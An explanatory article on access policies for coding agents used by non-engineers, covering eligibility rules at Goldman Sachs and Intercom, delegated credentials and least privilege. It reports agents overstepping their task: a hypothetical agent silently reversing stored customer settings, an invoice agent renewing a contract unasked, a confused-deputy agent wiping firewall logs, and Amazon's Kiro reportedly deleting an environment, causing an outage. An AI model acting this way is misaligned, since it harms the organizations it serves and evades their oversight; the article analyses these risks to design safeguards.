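# Access policies for coding agents operated by non-engineers inside organizations

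## Coding agents and how a software change reaches users

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and uses other software to carry out a task stated in ordinary language. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents called Claude Code and Codex, respectively. Software engineers were the main early users, but employees in support, sales, law and finance now use them too. Most of these employees are non-engineers, meaning their jobs and training do not include building or operating software. Non-engineers can hold any rank, including chief executive.

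An access policy sets out who in an organization may direct a coding agent, which systems the agent may access, and who checks what it did. Companies could mostly extend their existing rules for engineers, but often had no such rules for everyone else because of how software changes used to be made.

### What an agent does in one session

A coding agent can return text as a chatbot does, but it also has tools, which are functions that its AI model can call to read a file, edit it, run a command or search the web. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a session as three overlapping phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the code responsible, edit it and run the tests again. The model uses the output of each step to choose the next. Users don't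 have to say which files to open. They can have the agent propose a plan before it edits anything, interrupt it at any point, and have it save the work and submit it to colleagues at the end.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, classified by an AI model, with users in many occupations. A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and response. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The execution figure matters more for access policy, because deleting the wrong file is an execution decision.

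The harm a bad command can do depends on where the agent runs and how it is configured. When an employee starts Claude Code in a folder on a work computer, it can read that folder and run any command the employee could run. Codex has less access by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its defaults allow no network access, and on a user's own machine it runs inside a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system that typically confines it to the current working folder.

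### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company sells invoicing software whose account page has a switch labeled "Turn off payment reminders". Customers who want reminders see that the switch is off and turn it on, which stops the reminders, and then they complain. The support manager, who has never programmed, has answered these complaints for months. She asks a coding agent to relabel the switch "Payment reminders" and change it so that turning it on enables reminders.

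The invented company here must first decide who may start the agent and for what purpose. It lets its support manager direct the code change herself. In the past, she would have filed a request and waited for an engineer. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to reorganizing software development around agents, describes one option in between. Non-engineers explain a problem to the AI, which turns the conversation into a short written proposal. A product owner then accepts or rejects the proposal, and engineers direct the agent that builds it.

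To find the switch, the agent needs access to the company's repository, which is the shared store of a program's code and its change history. This requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a person or program use a system. The company therefore has to decide whose access the agent uses. The manager may not have a repository account. An engineer could lend her a token, but the system would then attribute everything the agent does to that engineer. The agent could also have its own account.

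Once inside, the agent creates a branch, which GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, defines in its glossary as a parallel version of a repository. Edits on a branch don't change the main version. The agent finds the text of the switch and the value that the switch controls, which is stored separately for each customer. A value of "yes" means that reminders are off. The agent could do what the manager asked by changing only the wording and the display, but it instead reverses the meaning of the stored value, so that "yes" now means reminders are on. It does not convert the thousands of records that customers saved under the old meaning.

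A branch protects only code. If the session also holds a credential for the customer database, the agent can alter customer records even while its code edits stay on the branch. Deciding what the agent can access is therefore separate from deciding whether it works on a branch.

The company must also decide which actions need the user's consent. The agent requests that consent through a permission prompt before it acts. The company can require a prompt for some commands, allow others without one and forbid the rest. Our manager might see a line of terminal text and a choice between yes and no, which gives her little information to base her answer on.

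The automated tests run next. These are small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. Many companies run them every time someone commits a change, which means saving it to the repository's history. In this case, the tests check that the switch saves and reloads a customer's choice, and they all pass. No one wrote a test to check whether choices saved last year still have the same meaning. The manager opens a preview with a new account, flips the switch both ways and is satisfied.

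The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others can check before it joins the main version. The company next has to decide who reviews it, a decision that is easy to overlook. GitHub notes in its guide to this workflow that some repositories require an approving review, which implies that others do not. Companies can enforce review through branch protection, a set of repository rules that block a merge until it meets conditions such as an approval and passing tests. The rules can also require approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for a named part of the code. Reviewers already have many pull requests to read. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That figure covers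 all users, including engineers.

Here the code owner is an engineer on the billing team. Within a few minutes, she sees that the change would restart reminders for every customer who had silenced them and stop them for every customer who relied on them. She asks for a step that converts the old records. The support manager passes the comment to the agent, which adds the step and a test for it, and the engineer approves. The change can now merge, or join the main version of the code.

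Customers still see the old switch until deployment, when the company installs the merged version in production, the live systems and data that customers or staff depend on. Some companies deploy every merge automatically, so approving the merge also approves the release. Others require a separate approval before deployment. In its playbook, Anthropic recommends letting an agent prepare a production release but requiring a named release manager to authorize it.

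The last decision is what to record. GitHub keeps the comments and commits of a pull request after the merge, so anyone can later look up what changed and who approved it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out that when an agent did the work, this history does not show which model ran, which tools it called or whether anyone was accountable for the outcome. They work at JFrog, a software-delivery company, and are proposing a logging format to record this missing information. In the invented case, if the manager had borrowed an engineer's token, the manager's name might not appear anywhere.

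### Programming skill as an unwritten control

A few years ago, none of these decisions would have come up for the support manager. She could not have changed the switch, so no one needed a rule about whether she was allowed to. The need to know programming acted as an unwritten access control for most of a company's staff. It was never complete, since office workers have built spreadsheets and small scripts for decades, some of them alarmingly important. But they could not in practice change the code of the company's main product, even where a careless administrator had given them access to it.

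The written controls that did exist assumed that the author of a change could later explain what they did and why. Kainan and Hershman describe review as questioning such a colleague. When an agent's session ends, no such colleague remains, and the support manager can explain only what she wanted.

It is hard to say how many non-engineers now use coding agents to change software. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% were knowledge workers rather than developers, and this group was growing more than three times as fast. But they mainly make things like reports and spreadsheets, so the figure doesn't show how many change software. Codex use outside technical jobs is also still low. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined companies outside OpenAI for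 which good data on job titles were available. For the average user in a legal role, Codex produced 1.9% of the text they got from OpenAI's two main tools, Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer.

Coding agents let people change software without knowing how to program, but the evidence so far suggests that they don't supply the judgment that used to come with that skill. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who produce software by prompting an AI, including 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, including its weaknesses, but differed in how consistently they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking. The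 answers are self-reported, and the professionals were more likely to be using the tools for work, so applying the findings to non-engineers inside a company is an inference. It seems fairly safe, since someone who can't read code can't check it by reading.

Anthropic's study of sessions seems to support the other side. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software-related occupations ended in what the researchers call verified success, against 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Sessions by people the classifier rated as novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. An accountant who knows which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert in this study, even if she has never programmed. By that standard, our support manager is probably an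 expert on the reminder switch.

The measure counts a session as successful if an AI model reads the transcript and judges that the user got what they set out to get, and if there is at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, committed work or the user's explicit confirmation. The reminder switch would have counted as a success before the billing engineer looked at it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not observe what happened to the code afterwards. Their result is good evidence that non-engineers can get an agent to produce what they asked for nearly as often as engineers can, but it does not show whether non-engineers would notice that the agent had also produced something else.

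### Three kinds of use

The support manager's change was to the company's product, so a mistake there can reach every customer. But this use of an agent has more safeguards already in place than any other, since the repository, tests and reviewers predate the agent. If a bad change still gets through, engineers can usually revert it, although that won't recall reminders already sent.

Internal tools, which a company's own staff use, tend to go through far fewer checks than software sold or shown to customers. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who built an app for managing school trips, a real problem for her and her colleagues at work. She took an online course, wrote a specification, had Google's app-building service generate the program, then tested it and worked through the bugs. The service made significant mistakes, but she ended up with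 the app she wanted. This is a single case, and she was more diligent than most people would be. Nothing in her process requires a second person to look at the code. An app for school trips could easily end up holding children's names and parents' phone numbers, and colleagues may keep depending on it after its builder changes jobs.

The third use involves no software change. Suppose the support manager asks the agent to turn reminders back on for the 300 customers who complained. If the agent has a credential for the live database, it can write one command, run it and report that it has finished. There is no branch or pull request, so a customer may be the first person to see the result. There is also no dependable way to undo the command, so any check has to happen before it runs. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that a user can undo the edits, but Anthropic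 warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

The same operation can fall under either heading. The step that converted the old reminder records changed live customer data, and it went through tests and the billing engineer's review because it was part of a pull request. If the manager's session had included a database credential, the agent could have run an almost identical command immediately, and she would have seen little difference between the two.

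## Which employees may use a coding agent

A company's eligibility rule sets who may direct a coding agent, so it determines whether the support manager could have started either session. It is the first control a company applies and also the crudest. It can stop her from opening the agent, but once she has opened it, other controls have to limit what the agent can read and change. Companies set this rule differently. Goldman Sachs, the US investment bank, took coding agents away from most of its traders and bankers in October 2026, while Intercom, which sells customer-service software, gave one to its whole staff.

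### Five eligibility rules

The table lists the main options in their simplest form. Companies can also combine them, for instance by letting everyone build prototypes but only engineers change the product.

| Rule | Who decides | What the employee must show | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all staff | Company leadership, once for everyone | Nothing beyond being employed there | On leaving the company |
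| Open after training | The team that runs the course | A completed course or a passed exercise | When the certificate expires, or after misuse |
| Case by case | The employee's manager and the owner of the affected system | A stated task and the data it needs | When the task is finished or the grant expires |
| Prototypes only | Leadership sets the rule, and engineers choose what to adopt | A working draft built on test data | At handover, for that project |
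| Engineers only | Leadership, by job category | An engineering role | On moving to another role |

With open access, no work is lost, since a support manager can start using the agent today. The added risk comes mainly from access that staff already have but have never been able to use. A sales manager may have had permission to query the customer database for years without knowing how to write a query, and an agent can write one for her. Open access is also hard to reverse, because people soon build routines around the tool.

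A training requirement delays the manager by the length of the course, and someone has to keep the course current. How much risk the requirement removes depends on what the course tests.

If the company grants access case by case, she describes the switch and the billing team agrees or refuses. This matches access to need most closely and gives the company a list of what staff want agents for. It works poorly for small jobs, because few people will fill in a form and wait two days for a change that an agent can make in ten minutes. Most will drop the idea or write one vague request that covers everything. It can also be hard to tell from the stated task what the agent will do, as it was with the reminder switch, so a grant needs to specify the systems and data the agent may use as well as the purpose.

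Under a prototype-only rule, a non-engineer builds a mock-up of the account page with made-up customers, and the billing engineers build the real one. The mock-up gives the engineers a much clearer request than a support ticket would, and the agent's code never reaches customers. The rule's weak point is delay, because if the engineers take three months to pick up a useful prototype, its builder has good reason to start using it as it is, with real data. The company then has an unreviewed internal tool that everyone still calls a draft. To prevent this, the company needs a test environment without live data and enough engineers to take over the prototypes.

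An engineers-only rule is the easiest to enforce, because personnel records already show who is an engineer. Under this rule, a manager who isn't an engineer but has been using an agent goes back to filing requests with the engineering team. The company's loss is hard to measure, because much of what she would have built would never have reached the top of the engineering queue. The rule also doesn't prevent mistakes by engineers' own agents, such as deleting the wrong file.

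### Goldman Sachs takes agents back from its traders

Goldman encouraged its non-engineers to build software during the first half of 2026. In March, its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said in the Bloomberg podcast episode *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI* (2026) that employees had begun building working applications themselves. In May, *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his remark that employees now brought prototypes instead of slides. In July, he praised "vibe coding" (producing software by prompting an AI) among non-technical staff. According to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), he told Bloomberg that traders and bankers had built tools this way and passed them to the bank's engineers to improve, which, as he described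 it, followed the prototype-only rule.

Goldman updated its internal guidance in October to restrict Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools mainly to engineers, according to a November 2 report by Bloomberg News, which saw the document. The "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept their access. Goldman has more than 12,000 developers among roughly 47,000 staff, by State of AI's figures, so the guidance excludes most employees.

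The traders had used the tools to monitor client trading flows, model market moves and positions, and produce text and graphics. Some were frustrated that they could no longer do so. Monitoring client flows sounds like daily work, which suggests that some of the tools had gone into regular use without an engineer taking them over. Prototype-only rules usually fail in this way.

Goldman spokesperson Nick Carcaterra said the bank makes certain AI tools available "to determine the best use cases" across the firm. According to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, *高盛收紧AI编程工具权限，部分交易员不满* (2026), he also said the bank runs trials of AI tools in different departments, then weighs productivity, risk management and other factors to decide who should have them long term. By this account, the traders' access was a trial that ended, though traders who relied on it in their daily work may not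 have seen it that way.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, a commentary in the German trade press, notes that the bank did not say which risk was decisive. Neither he nor 凤凰网 mentions an incident that prompted the change. Cornelißen repeats three possible risks from another outlet: leaks of non-public information, breaches of the barriers between trading and advisory work, and unchecked machine-written code. The barriers exist because a bank's advisers may know about a coming merger, for example, that its traders must not trade on. An adviser who has an agent build a shared tool from whatever files she can open could accidentally expose such information to traders.

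These accounts all rely on one Bloomberg article, which drew on a document, unnamed employees and a brief official response. They agree on what changed, but there is much less evidence about why.

Cornelißen also cites an earlier restriction in Hong Kong as a sign of the bank's caution, but that restriction had a different cause. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* reports that Goldman removed Claude from the internal AI platform there after reading its contract with Anthropic strictly. Employees lost access because of their location, regardless of their engineering skill.

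Goldman Sachs still supports the use of AI. Anthropic's engineers spent six months there helping to build Claude-based agents for trade accounting and client onboarding. Goldman's engineering teams run these agents. Staff across the firm also keep the in-house AI assistant for documents, drafting and data analysis. In American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026), Argenti welcomed banking's stricter controls and compared them to the rules of Formula 1 racing.

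Cornelißen considers the withdrawal crude because none of the likely risks required it. He argues that mandatory reviews and sandboxes could deal with unchecked code, restricted access rights and isolated environments could protect sensitive data, and clear rules could settle who approves and who runs a home-made tool. He is probably right that these controls would have let the traders keep working. But a bank has to build them and find people to operate them, whereas it can withdraw a tool almost at once. If Goldman discovered in September that traders' scripts were reading client data without review, it would have been sensible to restrict access first and reopen it later. Cornelißen acknowledges that outsiders don't know what safeguards the bank already had.

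### Intercom gives an agent to everyone

A month after opening Claude Code to the whole company, Intercom reported that more than a thousand people had access and over 300 used it each week. In the most recent week, employees had published 330 pages, and weekly views had passed 2,500. Sixty percent of staff at director level or above were active users, and employees had started bringing in teammates without help from the rollout team.

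Intercom does not break the thousand down by job. AI Engineer (2026) puts the company at roughly 1,400 employees, and a member of Intercom's platform team said in an interview with Aviator, a software company, that Intercom has between 300 and 400 engineers. That leaves 1,000 to 1,100 other staff, so the thousand could be nearly everyone outside engineering or a mixture of engineers and other staff. Only about three in ten people with access used the agent in a given week at that stage.

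Use then grew to more than 1,000 people a week, including non-engineers in sales, marketing and finance, according to On Rails' *Brian Scanlan*, a podcast interview with a senior Intercom engineer. DX's *Doubling productivity of your engineering team using AI* gives the same total and also lists operations. Even if all 400 of Intercom's engineers were among those users, at least 600 users worked in other jobs, which would be more than half of the company's non-engineers. Some of the 600 may be product managers or designers who already worked closely with code.

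Giving employees access took less work than supporting them afterward. In a separate post about its use of Claude Code, Intercom says help with setting up and repairing developer environments, the software a computer needs before anyone can change and test the company's code, is "very necessary" as more non-engineers use them. The company also runs reports on the creation and use of skills, reusable instructions that tell the agent how to do a particular job, and regularly reviews the most popular ones. The engineer whom Aviator interviewed said, "All I do these days is enable people using AI." His platform group has 20 to 30 engineers, or one for every 33 to 50 weekly users, and they also look after availability and costs. A company with three engineers and no platform group could not offer the same help, even if it bought the same licenses.

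It is harder to tell whether Intercom has widened access faster than it can review the resulting work. According to DX, research conducted with Stanford found that recent changes were improving the overall quality of Intercom's code. This is reassuring about the product but weak evidence about the finance team's scripts, because engineers presumably still make most changes to the product. The numbers in Intercom's own account measure activity, and a page with a wrong figure can still attract plenty of views. Intercom also sells an AI customer-support agent, which gives it a commercial reason to present its own use of AI favorably.

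Engineers make up about a quarter of the staff at both Goldman and Intercom, so the share of potential reviewers does not explain why the two companies chose opposite rules. A more likely explanation is that a mistake could do more harm at Goldman. Intercom's staff handle customer data, but a bank must also keep its trading desk apart from its merger advisers. If this is right, Intercom's experience is a better guide for other software companies than for banks.

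### Restricting the tool instead of the person

Other banks have turned to in-house tools instead of choosing between access for everyone and access for engineers only. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that BNY, another US bank, runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions through a governed in-house platform called Eliza. MUFG, a Japanese banking group, built its own alternative to Claude Code.

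An in-house platform such as BNY's Eliza makes eligibility matter less, because the bank can decide once which data an application built by staff may read and which actions it may take, and then let far more people build. But the platform is expensive, and staff can build only what it supports. The 400 solutions built on Eliza show that people use it, but not how many came from non-engineers or how often one went wrong.

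According to the same account, Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit. This works for people who can judge that code. The same rule would make our support manager answerable for a fault she had no way of seeing, and it would not have protected any customer from the wrong reminders.

In *Goldman's shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, an opinion piece in a financial-technology publication, Harrison (2026) expects more institutions to take AI tools away from traders and bankers, and thinks they will have good reasons. Banks that already have something like Eliza have less need to do so.

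### Whether restriction drives staff to unapproved tools

Employees who lose an approved agent may turn to an unapproved one. The company would then face the same risks without session records or central settings, and it would not know the code exists. Non-engineers want these tools. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) describes people with no coding experience who used Claude Code for tasks ranging from booking theater tickets to filing taxes. Employees who use an agent at home know what they would be missing at work, and Goldman's traders also had working routines to lose.

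Even so, the argument is weaker for coding agents than for chatbots. Anyone can paste a paragraph into a chatbot on a phone. To rebuild a monitor of client trades, a trader would have to install an agent on a machine the bank controls or copy client data to one it doesn't. Either step takes deliberate effort, could get the trader fired and gives the security team something to detect. A company therefore can't use a survey showing that many employees use unapproved chatbots to estimate how many would run an unapproved coding agent. Running one is much easier at a small firm where people install what they like on their laptops, and an engineers-only rule there may be almost unenforceable.

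凤凰网 and Cornelißen describe unhappy traders at Goldman but nobody who got around the restriction. Their reports do not settle whether anyone did, because only weeks had passed since the restriction began and an employee who had got around it would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

An approved substitute should reduce the temptation to use a workaround, as long as it does the same job. Goldman's in-house assistant can draft text and analyze data, which covers part of what the traders lost. Cornelißen writes that the affected teams have no internal replacement for the coding tools and that their work has slowed again. A company planning a similar withdrawal could first ask staff which tools they have built and depend on, then have engineers take over the few that matter most. That would remove the strongest motive for a workaround and show the company which tools staff had been running.

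### Training as a condition of access

Cornelißen treats much of Goldman's difficulty as a training problem because he thinks people who know what an agent can do with their access rights will build differently. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and a lot depends on what the training teaches.

In the survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, non-developers knew the weaknesses of AI-generated code as well as professionals did but fell short of them in checking it. A course that mainly warns staff that AI makes mistakes would therefore add little, and practice in checking code would help more.

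One way to do this is to give the employee a finished change with a hidden fault and ask what she would check before accepting it. For the reminder switch, a good answer would be to open an existing customer's account as well as a new one, which requires no programming. The exercise could use a copy of the system with invented data, so that mistakes harm nobody. The course could also cover which data she may show the agent, which kinds of commands can be destructive, and when to stop and ask an engineer. She would still be unable to check code by reading it, so passing should not exempt her changes from review.

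Certificates should expire fairly quickly, because coding agents and the systems a company connects to them change from month to month. Executives also have to meet the requirement, though they may be the least willing to take a course. Requiring certificates would rule out the informal spread that Intercom described, in which employees bring in their own teammates. A company that lets colleagues teach each other instead gets faster adoption, but it can't assume that later learners heard the same warnings as the first.

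### Job title, skill or task

Job title is the easiest basis for access to administer, because the personnel system updates it automatically and nobody has to judge anyone's ability. But it's a rough measure, as Goldman's exception for strats shows. In Anthropic's study of sessions, occupation made little difference to success. Title is probably better at predicting whether someone will notice what else the agent changed, but even for that purpose, a rule based on title will admit an engineer who has never seen the billing system and exclude an analyst who has maintained its reports for ten years.

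Testing for skill is fairer, but a company has to decide which skills to test for. Getting a useful result from a coding agent requires knowing the task, and catching side effects requires being able to check software, which an excellent accountant may not be able to do. It will often be easier to find these skills in two people than in one. This is an argument for pairing an employee who knows the work with an engineer who reviews it, rather than searching for the rare person who has both skills.

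The task is a better basis for granting access than job title or skill, because most of the risk depends on the task. A mistake in a chart that one person will read does little harm, but the same employee using the same agent can do a great deal of harm with a command that writes to the customer database. A rule based on title or skill treats both tasks the same, so it will be too strict for the chart or too loose for the database.

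But task-based access fails if it relies only on what employees say they intend to do. The company must be able to enforce the limits of each task, for example by giving the agent a credential that can read the billing code but cannot access live records. Until it can, limiting agents to engineers is a defensible temporary policy. After that, the support manager should be allowed to have the agent relabel the switch and send the change to the billing team. Her request to turn reminders back on for 300 customers should go to someone with authority over the live database, and so should the same request from an engineer who lacks that authority.

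## Whose access rights the agent uses

Most systems allow or refuse a request based on the account that makes it, so what an agent can do during a task depends on which account it uses. It can use the account of the person directing it, a service account shared with other people's agents, or its own account, which receives some of the person's rights for one task.

A hypothetical finance director can sign in to 40 systems after 18 years at her company. She asks a coding agent to compare March's supplier invoices with the company's payments and publish a report of the mismatches. The job requires access to two systems: the accounting system, which holds the invoices and payments, and the internal reporting site.

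### Three accounts the agent can use

The easiest arrangement is for the agent to use the director's own access rights. She starts the agent on her laptop, and it runs under her account there. When it needs the invoices, it uses a session or key that she has already saved on the laptop. The accounting system receives a valid request from her account, checks her rights and returns the data. Its log shows her name, as if she had opened the records herself. To cut off the agent's access, an administrator has to end her sessions and replace her passwords and keys, which also interrupts her own work.

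Letting an agent use its user's own account takes no setup, which helps explain why it is common. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes software-security advice, notes that many developers let agents run with their full permissions and accept actions automatically. A non-engineer who installs an agent on a work laptop will probably end up with the same arrangement unless the company has set up another. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards institute, warns that an agent using a local account can impersonate its user. Even an approval submitted through the user's account might come from the agent. Still, through that account the agent can't open anything the user couldn't.

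A shared service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, removes that protection. An administrator creates one for the finance team's agents, grants it whatever access the team's jobs are likely to need, and stores its key where the agents can use it. When the director makes her request, the accounting system receives that key and checks the service account's rights instead of hers. The log shows "finance-agent" whether the director or a trainee gave the instruction, so an investigator has to match the log's times against the agent's session records, if the company kept any. Disabling the key revokes the access but also stops every colleague's agent.

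The trainee can also use the agent to open things that her own account can't. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a "confused deputy". *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

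The key is another weak point. NIST notes that a static key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Coding agents often read such files. A shared account is reasonable when everyone who can direct the agent is already allowed to see everything the account can reach, such as a set of product manuals, but it is a poor choice for company finances.

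The remaining option is an agent identity, which is the agent's own account and lets the company tell its actions apart from a person's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains how such an agent can get access for a single job. When the director makes her request, a company service creates a task token, a digital record tied to her, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The service then exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works only for a particular system and action. The accounting system receives a request from the finance agent, acting for the director on the March comparison, and can refuse anything outside that task. The log can link the director, the agent, the task, the action and the result.

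An administrator can cancel this one task without locking the director out or stopping her colleagues' agents. But OpenAI warns that ending the task and revoking access are separate steps. A credential already issued to another service may keep working after the task ends, and revoking the credential does not stop work already under way.

Much of the technology already exists. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one app access to their account in another. Its traditional permissions can be coarse, but a newer extension lets a program request more specific ones. The company's own work is harder. It has to register its agents, define their roles and connect its systems to the service that issues credentials. An old accounting package that accepts only employees' accounts can't use these credentials until someone puts a gateway in front of it.

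### The rule for narrow delegation

Under narrow delegation, an agent may do only what the user's rights, the agent's role and the task's scope all allow. If U, R and T stand for those three sets of permitted actions, the agent's permissions are their intersection:

U ∩ R ∩ T

The rule includes the user's rights so that nobody can get around their own limits by asking an agent. The role excludes powers that the company doesn't want any agent to have, even when the user has them. The task's scope keeps the agent from doing other work that the user's rights and the role would allow.

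Suppose a director can reach 40 systems, and the agent's role allows six of them: accounting, reporting, expenses, budgeting, purchasing and the contract archive. If the director gives the agent a task that needs accounting and reporting, the agent gets access to those two. If the task also needed the treasury system, the agent would still get only those two and would have to stop and ask, because its role doesn't include treasury. If an analyst without access to accounting gave the agent the original task, the agent would get access only to reporting.

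The company needs to compare permissions within each system, not just the list of systems. In the accounting system, the director may read and edit records from any year and approve payments. The agent's role allows it to read records and draft corrections. The task requires only reading March's invoices and payments, so that is all the agent may do there. If the company compared only system names, the agent could approve payments while writing its report.

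Suppose other teams have borrowed the finance team's service account over the years, and it can now access 15 systems. The director herself cannot access four of them, including payroll.

| Account used | What the accounting system receives | What its log records | How to revoke access | What a mistake could touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director's own | A request from the director | Her name | End her sessions and replace her credentials | All 40 systems, with her full rights |
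| Shared service account | A request from the service account | The service account's name | Disable the key for everyone | 15 systems, including 4 she cannot open |
| Agent identity with delegated rights | A request from the agent, for her, on a named task | The agent, the director and the task | Cancel the task and its credentials | The report, plus any misuse of the March data it can read |

Suppose an employee asks the agent to "clear up the mismatches" and it takes this as an instruction to delete the unmatched invoices. If the agent is using her account, the accounting system deletes them. If it has only delegated rights that exclude deletion, the system blocks the deletion. The agent might still publish a wrong report, because delegation limits what a mistake can affect but doesn't make the agent's work correct.

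Writing the task's scope is the difficult part. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A scope that lists only systems and spending limits would allow the payment.

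A company can't always list in advance the actions an agent will need to take, either. This makes it harder to apply least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply that rule when an agent's actions are not fully predictable. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines. For instance, the director's agent might have permission to read both headcount and total salary by team, which together reveal the salary of anyone who is the only member of their team.

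The safer approach is to give the agent narrow access at first and have it request more when it gets stuck, as OpenAI recommends. But a company can't expect a finance director to specify database permissions. It could prepare sets of permissions for common jobs, such as a monthly reconciliation, and let her choose one. Someone who understands the systems would still need to set permissions for unusual jobs.

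### Access built up over a career

The director joined the company in operations, moved to purchasing, managed the takeover of a smaller competitor and then became head of finance. Each job gave her more access, and nobody removed the old access when she moved on. Specialists call this entitlement creep. In a typical month she opens nine of the 40 systems she can access. She has forgotten some of the others and never learned to use a few.

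An agent working through her account has no such limits. It can try the connections saved on her laptop one after another. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions may probe several routes to a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and delete entire datasets. If some payments were missing from the accounting system, the director would probably phone a colleague, but her agent might find an old administrator login for the competitor's ledger and try to correct the records there.

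The agent could also do this much faster than she could. If she were wrongly editing supplier records by hand, at one a minute, and noticed after ten minutes, she would have ten to repair. An agent making one change a second would have altered 600 in that time. Okta, which sells identity software, says agents perform 5,000 operations a minute, compared with 50 for a typical app. Those are a vendor's figures and agents vary a great deal, but even one change a second is too fast for a person to follow.

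Short-lived credentials keep old access from being reused. If a credential expires after 15 minutes, someone who finds it in a log next month can't use it, and access that the director granted the agent in April no longer works in June. But an agent making one change a second can still make 900 changes in 15 minutes. Narrow rights and a cap on the number of changes help more against a fast mistake than a short expiry time does. The joint guidance recommends rate limits and checking permissions at each request, because a decision made when the agent starts can be out of date by the time it acts.

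Access reviews reduce accumulated access. Every few months, each system's owner checks who can use it and removes people who no longer need it. If reviews cut the director's access from 40 systems to 12, an agent working through her account could cause damage in 28 fewer systems. Reviews tend to be slow, and a busy owner may approve everyone's access without checking. Starting with access that nobody has used for six months helps, since the company can restore it if someone complains.

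Agents' roles need the same treatment. A role that gives access to six systems this year could easily give access to 11 next year if people add a system for each new job and never remove one. Delegation would still limit each task to its own scope, but a badly written scope could then do more harm.

### The AWS Cost Explorer disruption

Even engineers can be wrong about what an account allows. In mid-December 2025, a disruption affected Cost Explorer, the tool Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The disruption involved Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, which an engineer was directing.

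The Financial Times reported the episode in early 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, they said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it determined the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the system ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

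Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports the company's view that AI's involvement was a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also said that Kiro by default requests authorization before acting, that the event did not affect core services such as computing and storage, and that no customers inquired about it. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

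The two accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Amazon's rebuttal does not mention Kiro's deletion of the environment, and it calls the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. The accounts openly disagree about what to blame and about a second outage that Amazon employees had described to the newspaper. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon also said, according to The Decoder, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

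AWS never released its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The public therefore doesn't know whether the engineer approved the deletion when prompted or had configured Kiro to proceed without approval.

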